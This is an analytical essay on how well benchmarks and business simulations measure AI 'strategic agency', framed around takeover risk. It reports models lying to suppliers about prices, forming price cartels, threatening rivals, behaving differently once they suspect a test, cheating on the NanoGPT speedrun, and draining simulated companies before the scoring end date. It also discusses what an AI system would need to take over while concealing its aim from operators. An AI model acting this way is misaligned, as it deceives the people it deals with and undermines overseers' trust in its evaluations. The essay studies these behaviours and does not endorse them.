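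Whether abilities rise together may also depend on what the model has read. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey, suggests that reinforcement learning in reasoning domains mostly draws out knowledge a model already has. It reports that training in other domains helps little with subjects such as abstract logic, which are rarer in the original training text. If the same is true of strategy, transfer from programming to strategy might be easier than the lack of strategic benchmarks suggests, because ordinary text is full of diplomacy, office politics and fraud. However, reading about fraud is not the same as practising it, and neither work tests whether training on programming makes a model better at winning allies. A direct test would train one of two copies of a model further on long programming tasks alone, then have both negotiate with the same opponents.

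### Scholl's objection and the replies

Even if that experiment found transfer, it wouldn't give a date at which strategic agency becomes dangerous. Adam Scholl's essay *The “Length” of “Horizons”* argues that time horizons can't be expected to give one either. Tasks, he argues, are hard in different ways. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory, and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail through the Northwest Passage, but it makes no sense to call Amundsen's achievement three-fifths as hard. Digging a canal across Mexico with a shovel is hard because it takes so much physical energy, while discovering the laws of electromagnetism is hard for quite different reasons. Scholl also applies the measure to people, the only capable agents known so far, and can't think of any useful sense in which Isaac Newton's exceptional productivity came from a long time horizon.

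Scholl also concludes that the case for time horizon's predictive value is weak, though he does not claim it has none. He expects AI systems to master a computer cursor before they can improve themselves rapidly, just as people built canoes before spaceships. But records of Stone Age canoeing would not have helped anyone to date the moon landing. Progress on simple tasks would be much more informative if simple and transformative skills lay on one shared scale, so that a gain in simple skills was a known amount of progress towards transformative ones. Scholl sees little reason to believe that time horizon is such a scale. He allows that a strange measure can still be useful, as Raven's Matrices, a test made of abstract patterns, has turned out to be for people.

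One commenter replies that AI systems needn't pass a test designed around human abilities. Working memory limits what people can do, so it is a good guide to their general ability. Aliens with vast working memories might also vary in working memory, but something else would limit them, so the differences would hardly matter. By the same reasoning, a measure that is useless for comparing Newton with his contemporaries might be good for comparing AI models. Scholl answers that people remain the main source of evidence about agents.

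The commenter is right on this narrow point, since human time predicts AI success on METR's software tasks whether or not it explains Newton. But the reply weakens the case for using a software benchmark to measure strategic agency. If AI abilities don't come in the combinations familiar from people, an AI's excellent programming is weak evidence that it has the social judgement an equally accomplished human engineer might have.

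Another commenter compares METR's trend to scaling laws. Researchers found that a language model's errors in predicting text fall predictably with scale, and that models with fewer errors tend to do better on a very wide range of tasks, though no theory explained why. A trend in time horizons could be useful in the same way. A stable correlation with strategic agency would be enough without a theory, and Scholl's own example of Raven's Matrices supports this. However, researchers could compare the predictions of scaling laws with results on many tasks, and nobody has a series of measurements of strategic agency to compare with METR's. Scholl adds that the evidence for scaling laws is stronger than for horizons, and that even scaling laws leave it unclear when transformative AI will arrive.

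A third participant would move from even odds to perhaps two to one that the time-horizon approach works across domains, based on METR's comparison of them. The comparison also makes this commenter slightly more confident that horizons double within months in many fields, but slightly less confident that the horizon in one field matches the horizon in another. In the commenter's view, it gives almost no information about how good AI systems are at taking over the world at any particular time. This is a fair reading of METR's results, which support a common growth rate much better than a common level. To forecast dangerous agency from a growth rate, we would also need to know how much strategic ability today's systems have and how much a takeover requires, and software horizons don't measure either.

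## Simulated businesses, strategy games and contests with people

The controlled tests that come closest to measuring strategic agency have an agent run a simulated business or play a game against other players, so it has to deal with parties whose interests differ from its own. The business simulations usually span a simulated year or more and score the agent by how much money it has at the end.

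### A year with a vending machine

The best known of these simulations is *Vending-Bench 2*, from Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI systems run simulated and real businesses. The agent starts with $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco, and its score is its bank balance after one simulated year. It searches the internet for suppliers, orders goods by email, moves them from storage to the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on price, weather, season and day of the week. The machine's spot costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. A full year takes 3,000–6,000 messages, and the model writes 60–100 million tokens (words or parts of words).

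Some suppliers try to cheat by quoting unreasonable prices, or by advertising one offer and then switching to a worse one. Honest suppliers still bargain for as much as they can get. Deliveries run late, trusted suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers demand expensive refunds without warning. The agent has to decide whom to trust, keep some money in reserve and stay organised for a year, which covers more of the six requirements than METR's programming tasks do. But the agent is given its goal and told that only the final bank balance counts, so it sets its own subgoals only within a very small business.

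In late September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Vending-Bench with an average of $15,515 over five runs. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper OpenAI model, came second with $14,428. Claude Opus 5 was third with $11,182. These are large returns on $500, but Epoch AI reports that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, roughly four times what Astra made. Because this figure isn't an average over people who took the test, it doesn't show that an ordinary shopkeeper would beat Astra.

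Andon Labs fits a straight line to the record scores and finds that they have risen by about $822 a month. At that pace, the leading model would take almost five more years to reach $63,000, whereas the software horizon has grown exponentially. But one vending machine has a limited number of customers, so an agent ten times better at business could not sell ten times as many drinks from it. The difference in growth alone therefore doesn't show that strategic skill grows more slowly than software skill.

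### Why some newer models earn less

The line through the record scores leaves out every model that didn't set a record, and several recent models fell well short. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged $10,937, more than two newer models from the same company, Claude Opus 5.5 ($9,235) and Claude Fable 5.1 ($5,422). It also finished ahead of OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Sol ($9,619), but the published margins of error for Opus 4.7 and Sol overlap, so their order could be chance. The gap between Opus 4.7 and Fable 5.1 is much less likely to be chance, since Opus 4.7 made twice as much.

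Software horizons have generally risen from one generation of models to the next. If a longer software horizon reliably brought better business sense, a company's newer models should rarely earn so much less than its older ones. There are at least three possible explanations for the lower earnings, and the implications for strategic agency depend on which are correct.

Andon Labs first studied a drop in performance closely when Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse than Opus 4.7. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) lists mistakes typical of far weaker models. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and in one run it paid over $9,000 for a "membership". Opus 4.7 talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. Opus 4.8 also often left its vending machine mostly empty and rewrote the same strategy document about a hundred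 times per run.

Memory loss may be part of the cause. An agent can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when its record grows too long, the surrounding software replaces it with a summary. Opus 4.8 did much better when Andon Labs lowered its reasoning effort from "Max" to "High", although it still trailed Opus 4.7. On Max, it wrote about five times as much reasoning, which led to more than twice as many summaries. Andon Labs suspects that the extra reasoning made the model forget things. If so, part of the drop came from how the software managed the model's notes and could disappear with a change of settings.

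Opus 4.8 may also have earned less because it was more honest. Andon Labs had caught Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and another Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, deceiving others and seeking power over competitors, for example by lying about having paid refunds. It found only price-fixing in Opus 4.8, and less of it. But honesty doesn't explain why Opus 4.8 paid swindlers or let its machine run empty, and Andon Labs reports that GPT-6 Astra, the most successful model on the leaderboard, never lied.

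A third explanation is that the agent recognises the test. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (November 2026), a Chinese news report based on a post by Andon Labs, reported that Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth. The model realised that it was in a test and recalled details of the benchmark's published paper, including that every product has a set price sensitivity and a base level of sales. When a supplier failed, it suspected a trap, and it doubted that the businesses it dealt with were real. It placed only small orders, so it missed the wholesale discount, and it haggled weakly. Some of its suspicions were correct, since the benchmark's description says that suppliers may cheat or go bankrupt.

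Which of these explanations is right affects how to read a low score as an early warning. A model that is bad at spotting swindlers lacks an ability that a takeover would require. But if a model earns little because it suspects it is being tested, it might behave quite differently when it believes the stakes are real, and its low score would then be falsely reassuring. The final bank balance is the same in both cases, so someone has to read the record of the run to tell them apart.

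### Lies, cartels and price wars

Andon Labs reads the records and counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model could see, or if the model's reasoning shows that it invented the number on purpose. In one run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had actually paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those lower prices. In another, it was paying $1.35 per soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a price it had requested but failed to get. The competing supplier matched the $1.00 price.

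In this small example of modelling and influencing others, the agent worked out what the supplier would believe and made money from it. It is less certain that the trick would work on a person, because the supplier is a language model. Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) argue in *CEO-BENCH* that a simulated supplier in Vending-Bench can reward an agent for promises that no real business would believe. A human wholesaler might ask to see an invoice. But companies are starting to give purchasing and customer service to AI agents, so an ability to fool language models could become useful to a deceptive system.

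Vending-Bench Arena adds competitors. Several agents run vending machines at the same location and can email each other, trade, cooperate or start price wars, but each is scored separately. In four games between GPT-6 Sol, Opus 5.5 and xAI's Grok 4.7, GPT-6 Sol won three and averaged $10,530, compared with $8,094 and $7,930 for the other two. All three had made more when they played alone. Even perfect strategists would earn less in the Arena because the three machines share the same customers, so the lower earnings don't show that the models handle rivals badly.

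The more interesting evidence is how the agents treated one another. Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its arena games. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it. This is a recognisable strategy, since a seller gains most from a price floor when it undercuts the floor and its rivals respect it. Earlier Claude models had used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices, and Opus 4.8 threatened a rival with a price war that the rival could not afford.

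An agent that makes such threats understands something about bargaining power. In these runs, Opus 4.8 also recognised that people might object to its actions, but that alone did not stop it. Before joining one cartel, it considered in its written reasoning whether the arrangement was collusion that someone could report, then went ahead after deciding that the rules did not forbid it. Andon Labs found that when it declined to collude, it seemed to be motivated more by avoiding a penalty in the simulation than by ethics. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had written that integrity matters more than short-term gains.

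### Startups with hidden opponents

Other researchers think a vending machine is too simple a business to test strategy. Chen and colleagues object that Vending-Bench involves a narrow set of decisions in a largely stable environment. In *YC-Bench*, He, Jain and colleagues (2026) add that its feedback comes too fast. An agent that sets a bad price sees its sales fall the next day, whereas a real business often has to accept a loss now for a possible gain much later. They also point out that a Vending-Bench agent can examine a dishonest supplier's offer before committing to it.

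In YC-Bench, an agent runs a startup for a simulated year with $200,000 and a fixed staff. It chooses contracts, assigns employees to them and pays wages that go up with every completed contract. About a third of the clients are dishonest. Once the agent accepts one of their contracts, the amount of work grows until the deadline is almost impossible to meet, and a missed deadline costs 35% of the advertised reward. These clients offer attractive rewards, so the agent can't use the reward to avoid them. It has to notice that contracts with certain clients keep failing. It also has to record this in its notes, because the software deletes everything else in the conversation except the last 20 turns.

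He and colleagues ran 12 models three times each. Only three consistently finished with more than the $200,000 they started with, and seven lost money on average. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best average, $1.27 million, followed by GLM-5, a Chinese model, with $1.21 million at one-eleventh of the running cost. GPT-5.4 also averaged more than $1 million. The successful models concentrated on one or two clients early on, because contracts require up to 50% less work once a client trusts the company.

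Half the models accepted contracts from dishonest clients more often than they would have by choosing at random. This failure caused 47% of bankruptcies, according to He and colleagues. Poor judgement may not explain every case, because the best predictor of success was how much a model used its notes. Some agents may have had enough evidence to identify a cheat but lost it when the software deleted the conversation. The dishonest clients are also much simpler than human cheats. They don't talk their way out of trouble or change their methods after the agent catches on, so a list of names to avoid is a complete defence.

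CEO-Bench, by Chen and colleagues, simulates a more complicated business. The agent runs a fictional software company for 500 simulated days, starting with $1 million and no customers. It can use 34 tools to set prices, buy advertising, fund research, negotiate with large customers and post on social media. The company's potential customers belong to 26 groups with different tastes, which the agent has to infer from sales records and complaints. Research takes days or weeks to produce results, and a mistake may show up only later, when customers leave.

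Sixteen models took the test three times each, and only three models ever finished with more than the $1 million they started with. The best runs earned $12.6 million for Claude Fable 5, $11.3 million for GPT-5.6 Sol and $2.4 million for Claude Opus 4.8. These figures overstate the models' typical performance because they leave out each model's two worse runs. GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt around day 190 in both of its other runs. For a single system with determined opponents, those two bankruptcies would matter more than the $11.3 million.

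A simple program that uses no language model did better than all of them, making $15.8 million. It keeps its prices fixed, advertises to a few groups of customers and adjusts the company's computing capacity to recent use. Chen and colleagues found its settings by trying many combinations in the simulator and reporting the best, whereas the agents had to learn about the market during a single run, with their own money at risk. The result shows that a fairly simple strategy would have beaten the models, but not that a person in the agent's position would have found it.

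Chen and colleagues also estimate that a company could make at most about $2.2 billion in the simulation, about 170 times Fable 5's best result. They add up what all 26 groups would pay at the highest prices each would accept, then subtract costs and an allowance for friction. A real manager would not know those prices, so the estimate is mainly evidence that the test won't become too easy soon.

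Chen and colleagues also tested how the competitor affects CEO-Bench's difficulty. The competitor is a formula that raises customers' expectations as the agent's product improves, by 20–50% of the agent's improvement in the standard version. When they weakened the competitor, Claude Sonnet 4.6 generally did better, and when they removed it, the task became significantly easier. This is direct evidence that pressure from an opponent, even one that is only a formula, lowers an agent's results when the length of the task stays the same. METR's tasks have no opponents, so they can't measure this effect.

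The other experiment cut the simulation from 500 days to 50. None of the models tested finished with more than the starting money, although they had far less to remember and less time for errors to accumulate. Chen and colleagues conclude that models are weak at coordinating decisions even towards a short-term goal. But a shorter run also leaves less time to earn back spending on advertising and research, so the poor results may partly reflect the slow growth of a new company. The experiment still suggests that models struggle with more than keeping track of a long task.

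The stronger models behaved more like strategists. In the first four simulated weeks, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 predicted their cash balance four weeks ahead much more accurately than three of the weakest models. They also spent a larger share of their advertising money on the channel that worked best for each group of customers, which they had to work out because the simulator doesn't show it. These measures are better evidence than the final balance of how well an agent judges when feedback is slow or unclear, because they show whether it understood its situation before luck could affect the results much.

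### Do the simulations agree with each other?

If these simulations measured the same strategic ability, they should rank models in a similar order, but the published results give several reasons to doubt that they do. Opus 4.8 did much worse than Opus 4.7 on Vending-Bench 2, but on CEO-Bench its best run made $2.4 million, compared with about $71,000 for Opus 4.7. Sonnet 4.6 did better than Gemini 3 Flash on Vending-Bench but worse on YC-Bench, which surprised He and colleagues. On CEO-Bench, Gemini 3 Flash went bankrupt in all three runs and Sonnet 4.6 in only one.

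Three runs per model are too few to rank the models, particularly when one model can make $11 million or nothing. The differences may also plausibly have causes other than strategy. CEO-Bench requires the agent to write programs and query databases, so it rewards software skill much more than emailing suppliers does. The software around the model also affects results. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both did worse on CEO-Bench inside their developers' own programming tools, Claude Code and Codex, because they took far fewer actions per simulated day. Chen and colleagues suspect that instructions written for software engineering caused this.

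Business strategy may be several abilities, such as bargaining, analysing data and keeping good notes. A company can hire different people for these, but a single AI system that tried to take over would need all of them at once, so its weakest ability might matter more than its average.

### Strategy games

Business simulations reward profit, and rivals often play a minor part in them, but rivals are central to the board game Diplomacy. Seven players each control a European power. They negotiate in private, then write down their moves and reveal them at the same time, and they are free to break their promises. To win, a player usually needs help from others who also want to win.

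In 2022, Meta presented Cicero, an AI system that played Diplomacy against people online. In 40 games, it scored more than twice the human players' average. He et al. cite it as evidence that language models can negotiate and plan over the long term with imperfect information. But a separate planning program predicted what the other players would do and chose Cicero's moves, while the language model wrote messages to support them.

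Cicero could win the cooperation of people who were trying to beat it, at a time when language models had software horizons of minutes at most. A low software horizon on a benchmark therefore doesn't rule out skill at dealing with opponents, at least when developers build a system for that purpose. But Cicero could only play Diplomacy, so it could not have rented a server or recognised that a real-world treaty was worth breaking.

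Larger games have been harder for AI agents. CivRealm (2024) is a test based on the Civilization games, in which a player manages resources and diplomacy over a long period. Both agents built on language models and agents that had learned by trial and error struggled with the full game. Those results are too old to show what current models could do, but they do show that Cicero's success did not carry over easily to a game with more kinds of decisions.

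Most of these tests score an agent only by what it achieves. MACHIAVELLI, which Pan and colleagues introduced in 2023, was an early attempt to score the agent's methods too. It consists of 134 text adventure games with over half a million scenes. The agent earns points for achieving goals, and labels on the scenes record how much power it gained, how much harm it did and which ethical rules it broke. Pan and colleagues found some tension between earning points and behaving well, but they could also make agents less harmful. Andon Labs' profit score has no such labels, so its staff have to search the transcripts for lies. MACHIAVELLI's weakness is that human writers fixed the stories in advance, so the agent can't provoke a counterattack that the writers didn't plan.

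Games can also test how a model responds to a disaster. In *Minecraft*, players gather materials, build things and survive among monsters that attack without any plan. Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* describes a 141-hour test by Vals AI in which GPT-6 Astra got further than any previous AI system. Astra then put its most valuable items in one chest near its bed, the point where a player returns after dying. A single monster blew up the bed and the chest, destroying the items. For several hours afterwards, Astra did almost nothing except grow potatoes.

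This is only one run, but it is useful because the most relevant part is the loss, which a score for the furthest point reached would hide. Astra was able to accumulate a lot, but it carelessly lost everything at once to a monster that wasn't looking for the chest, as a human opponent would have been. An agent in hiding can't safely keep everything it needs in one place, and after a loss it has to rebuild its position instead of stopping.

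### How far each test reaches

The table compares the main tests on the six requirements for strategic agency. The entries are judgements about each test's design, not how well models do on it.

| Requirement | Vending-Bench 2 and Arena | YC-Bench | CEO-Bench | Diplomacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting its own subgoals | Only within one small shop | Choice of contracts and clients | Wide choice of products, customers and research | Choice of targets and allies |
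| Modelling and influencing others | Bargaining with simulated suppliers; rival agents in the Arena | Detecting cheats, but no persuasion | Inferring tastes; some negotiation | Central, and against people in Cicero's case |
| Gathering and budgeting resources | Yes, from $500 | Yes, with wages that keep rising | Yes, including long-term investment | Territory and armies, but no money |
| Judging with slow or unclear feedback | Partly; sales react quickly | Yes, through repeated failures | Yes, with delays of weeks | Yes; a false ally may wait several turns |
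| Avoiding irreversible errors under opposition | Scams and bankruptcy | Bankruptcy through hidden cheats | Bankruptcy; the competitor is a formula | A betrayal can eliminate a player |
| Staying coherent over long periods | A simulated year and thousands of messages | A simulated year with little memory | 500 simulated days, with memory cleared weekly | One game |

No single test covers every requirement well. CEO-Bench is the best test of judgement and investment but has the least human-like opponents, and Diplomacy is the reverse. In each test the agent's employer wants it to succeed, so the agent doesn't have to conceal its overall aim from the people who run its computers. Bostrom's single system would have to do that for most of its plan.

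### Whether a good player would succeed outside the game

It is reasonable to think these skills carry over to real businesses. Andon Labs based the cheating suppliers and other complications in Vending-Bench 2 on what it had learned from running real vending machines. Comparing offers, recognising scams and remembering past promises are useful in any business. The simulation also requires no unusual reflexes or special equipment, since most of the work is writing emails, which the same model could send to real people.

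A simulation has an end date, and a sensible player takes advantage of it. On CEO-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol let its customers dwindle to zero by day 420, and Opus 4.8 lost all of its customers about halfway through. Both kept the cash and finished among the top three, because the scoring counted money but not the company's future. Vending-Bench 2 also ignores any profit the agent might have made after the simulation ends. An agent can cheat a supplier in the last weeks of the year without suffering from the damaged relationship. A real supplier might sue, and other suppliers might hear about it.

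The rules are also fixed before the game starts. A competitor in CEO-Bench can raise customers' expectations, but it can't complain to a regulator, hire away the agent's staff or persuade the hosting company to switch the agent off. Opponents in a takeover could do all three. A score against opponents with a fixed set of responses may therefore overstate how well an agent would cope with opponents who can invent new ones.

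Training could make the problem worse, as it can with programming exercises, because a model might score higher by learning how simulated customers behave. Fable 5.2 remembered the Vending-Bench paper, which shows that some of this knowledge is already available to models, although it seems to have made Fable 5.2 too cautious to use it well.

Other features make the scores understate an agent's abilities. YC-Bench and CEO-Bench delete most of what the agent has seen, and a developer could easily give it a better memory. An agent that suspects every customer is part of a test might trade normally with real ones. These simulations therefore give only weak evidence of how dangerous a model would be, whether its score is high or low.

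TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) points out that Opus 5's conduct in the simulation doesn't prove that it would act the same way in a live business. Researchers could test this by running the same models in a simulated business and a similar real one, then comparing the models' rankings. If the rankings matched, a cheap simulation could replace an expensive experiment, at least for business.

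In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI systems think of their own businesses and compete to make the most profit in the real world, so they choose much more of the plan than in Vending-Bench. The ventures it lists include Santa Picked Up, with four sales and a loss of $177, and Same Day Funeral Programs, with two sales and a loss of $503. Finding a business that strangers will pay for seems much harder than running one whose customers a simulator supplies. New human businesses often lose money at first too, so a fair comparison would need people given the same budget and time.

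## Expert-judged research and records from inside AI companies

Research is harder to judge than a real business, which customers judge by buying from it or not. Experts have to decide whether a research question was worth asking and whether the answer holds up, and they may change their minds years later. Strategic agency also requires good judgement when feedback is slow or unclear, so research is a useful place to look for that judgement. It matters most for the route to takeover through automated AI research, because agents on that route would eventually have to replace the people who direct them.

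### Work that METR's staff judged themselves

The November update by Kinniment and colleagues included two tasks that call for judgement: designing AI evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments. Models fell short on both, and METR's staff considered none of the models' evaluation designs useful.

Newsroom America also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. A design may clear the bar without being good enough for METR to use, which would reconcile this improvement with the finding that no design was useful. Newsroom America doesn't explain where METR set the bar or how many designs its staff rated, so it's unclear how far Opus 5.5 is from producing a useful design.

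Designing an evaluation is a good test of judgement because the mistakes show up late. The designer has to guess how future models will behave, where they might cheat and whether people will interpret a high score correctly. A program can check that the evaluation runs, but a bad evaluation can also run without errors. Scoring arguments tests whether a model recognises good work. A model that can't do this has trouble improving by trial and error, since it may generate ten ideas and keep the wrong one.

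Human judges make these tests slow and expensive to repeat. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative evaluations and said he wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026) went further in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* and gave agents whole research questions with no published answers. The agents did the engineering, but the original researchers rejected their results. There were only two case studies, and researchers may be strict judges of work that competes with their own. Still, the agents failed at the part of the work that no program could check. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) answers "No", based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval.

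### The budget at which people become cheaper

An agent can also have poor ideas on a problem where a program measures every improvement. METR (2026) proposed measuring this weakness in money with the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than the person on a smaller budget and less on a larger one. The budget covers computing power for experiments as well as the agent's running costs or the person's pay.

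METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 improvements since May 2024 had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. Two prolific contributors told METR, in effect, that cutting the time by another 1% now takes about 16 hours of work. Most of those hours go into ideas that don't work. At $150 an hour, that work costs $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500.

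METR then did six long runs in which agents tried to speed up the 78th record, a training run of about 86 seconds. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 made the training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The estimated expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. At METR's rate, $10,000 spent on people would buy a gain of about 4%, so people are clearly the better use of a large budget.

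A company couldn't double the gain by running the agent again. METR explains this with a model of apple-picking. An agent quickly picks all the apples it can reach, leaving none for a second run. People pick more slowly but can reach higher apples.

The maintainer of the speedrun thought about 70% of the agents' contributions were good enough to include in principle. He called one low-level optimisation by GPT-5.5 the "coolest one" and described most of the others as parameter tweaking. The agents also tried to cheat several times, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the finish. They could run experiments competently for days but rarely came up with anything new.

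The dollar figures are rough. Experiments made up around 70–90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks better software would lower costs considerably, though it doubts the largest speedups would grow. A different estimate of human labor costs would also change every horizon. METR's broader conclusion is less sensitive to these choices. Even $3,300 is far less than the roughly $250,000 of human effort that The Decoder cites for the whole contest.

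Newer models probably do better than the ones METR tested. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* describes 153 autonomous runs by 18 models on a related contest to improve the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model during training. Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest model in METR's experiment, closed 39.4% of the gap that Prime Intellect uses as its scale, while Opus 5 closed 53.6% and Fable 5 closed 81.7%. These are best results, not averages, and they don't show what people would have charged for the same progress. But they make it risky to treat METR's $3,300 as the current limit.

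### Task records from OpenAI and Google

METR and Prime Intellect chose the problems for their agents. AI companies can instead examine how agents handle the tasks that the companies' own researchers give them every day. OpenAI published such records in September 2026 and updated them in November. Google released similar figures with its Gemini 4 Argon model, but they cover only one period, so they don't show a trend.

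For its September figures, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded and grouped tasks by the estimated time a person would need. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. A recorded success therefore often reflects the work of both an agent and a researcher.

OpenAI also announced in September that it had an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that people can direct to do clearly specified research, including some that would take an experienced person a few days. The definition doesn't specify a success rate. In the November update, OpenAI estimated that agents working alone succeeded on 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, up from 13% in March. Agents that fail about two-thirds of these tasks can still be useful, but someone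 has to check their work to find the failures.

Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. If a lab delegated four monitoring tasks for every one of these coding tasks, agents would succeed about 68% of the time, but the same agents would succeed only about 36% of the time if the proportions were reversed.

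During the year, OpenAI's researchers increasingly delegated longer and higher-level tasks, which would hold down the success rate even as the agents improved. The figures are also biased in the agents' favour, because OpenAI's September analysis left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Those tasks probably include a disproportionate amount of research that even an expert would struggle to grade, so the company's records share some of the benchmarks' bias towards work with a clear result.

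### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

Naam uses these records to argue that the famous charts are misleading about real work. He calculates from the records that the 80% horizon is nine minutes for Google's models and 16 minutes for OpenAI's. He also converts the models' scores on capability indexes to METR-style 80% horizons, which come to about six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, or 41 and 33 times as long. He finds that the original AI 2027 forecast was too high by a factor of more than 100.

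Part of the 33-fold gap comes from that conversion. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart Naam reproduces is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, which is 15 times his figure for OpenAI. The rest of the gap depends on extrapolating METR's results to newer models. Those models may well have nine-hour horizons on METR's tasks, but this is a prediction.

METR and OpenAI may also be counting different people's time. METR times skilled people who are new to a project, and Naam notes that an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the company's code, its 16-minute task could take a newcomer 160 minutes, which would shrink the gap from 33-fold to about threefold. This adjustment is unnecessary if OpenAI's estimates already assume a newcomer.

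Task length in minutes is also a poor measure of ability for short tasks. Fithian found that difficulty on METR's tasks hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. If the same is true of tasks inside OpenAI, an agent with a 16-minute horizon is almost as capable as one with a 30-minute horizon, and nearly half of the 33-fold ratio reflects hardly any difference in ability.

Naam's adjustment for bad requests and faulty tools raises his figure for OpenAI. Unsolvable requests greatly affect an 80% horizon because if a fifth of all requests were impossible, even a perfect agent could complete at most 80%. The table uses OpenAI's published rates to estimate the effect roughly. It applies METR's formula to the two groups of tasks, treating them as about 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the geometric mean of each range's endpoints.

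| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours (OpenAI) | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours (OpenAI) | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

If 10% of the October tasks were impossible, the implied 80% horizon on the remaining tasks rises from 16 minutes to 26, and if 20% were impossible, it rises to 44. (The unadjusted 16 minutes matches Naam's adjusted figure by coincidence, since two groups of long tasks are too little data to estimate performance on short ones reliably.) A modest disagreement about how many tasks were impossible can therefore change the result almost threefold, but even 44 minutes is far below nine hours, so the adjustment alone can't close the gap.

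The table also offers evidence on Naam's claim that the gap is growing. At 80% success, the implied horizon hardly moved in seven months, which supports his claim. At 50%, it more than doubled, with a doubling time of about five months, only somewhat slower than METR's benchmark trend. The agents improved much more on long tasks they used to fail than in their reliability on short ones. A researcher who checks every result benefits from the improvement at 50%, but the 80% row is more relevant to someone who wants to hand over work without checking it.

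Naam is right that a benchmark horizon of many hours doesn't mean agents can be trusted with many hours of real work. OpenAI reports worse results on employees' tasks than on METR's original suite, according to Newsroom America. Naam's exact multiples are much less certain. A constant 33-fold gap would be a lag of only about five doublings, or a year and a half at METR's latest rate, so whether the gap is constant matters more than its size.

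### Faster progress at Anthropic

METR's investigation of Anthropic found that agents had a large effect on the pace of research despite their unreliability. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing its staff, and METR published the results on 5 November 2026.

Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch index, which covers models it hasn't released. As The Indian Express reports, METR estimated that scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The company had made about two years of progress in one, by its earlier standard. Unreleased models contributed to the estimate. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that an earlier figure of about 1.7 rose to 1.9 when METR included the newest of them. (RSI is recursive self-improvement,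 in which AI systems develop their own successors.)

According to Rodriguez, in *AI is now building AI twice as fast*, the philosopher Toby Ord points out that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump. Without that jump, Ord reads the same scores as showing progress about 1.4 times as fast. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of its evidence that Anthropic allowed it to publish. METR did repeat the analysis with other statistical methods and other sets of benchmarks and models, and almost every version gave a figure near two. The range in METR's overall judgement, 1.3 to 3, includes Ord's figure.

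Anthropic's speed-up also looks smaller when compared with other companies' models than with its own past. Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, in which case some of the acceleration would end once it had caught up.

The cause is harder to establish than the speed-up. METR is confident that Anthropic did not accelerate by increasing its training computation faster than before. Its best guess is that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If that share applies to the added speed, AI assistance alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, or 1.3 times on Ord's reading. The timing is consistent with a large role for AI, since the acceleration began around when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours, but other things could have changed that month too. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster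 growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration and AI's contribution is uncertain.

Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but says the details are commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics doubt whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. According to thezvi, METR's researchers did not expect to find a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they saw what they hoped to see. For now, the 80% figure is still an expert opinion and gives people less to debate than the measured change in scores.

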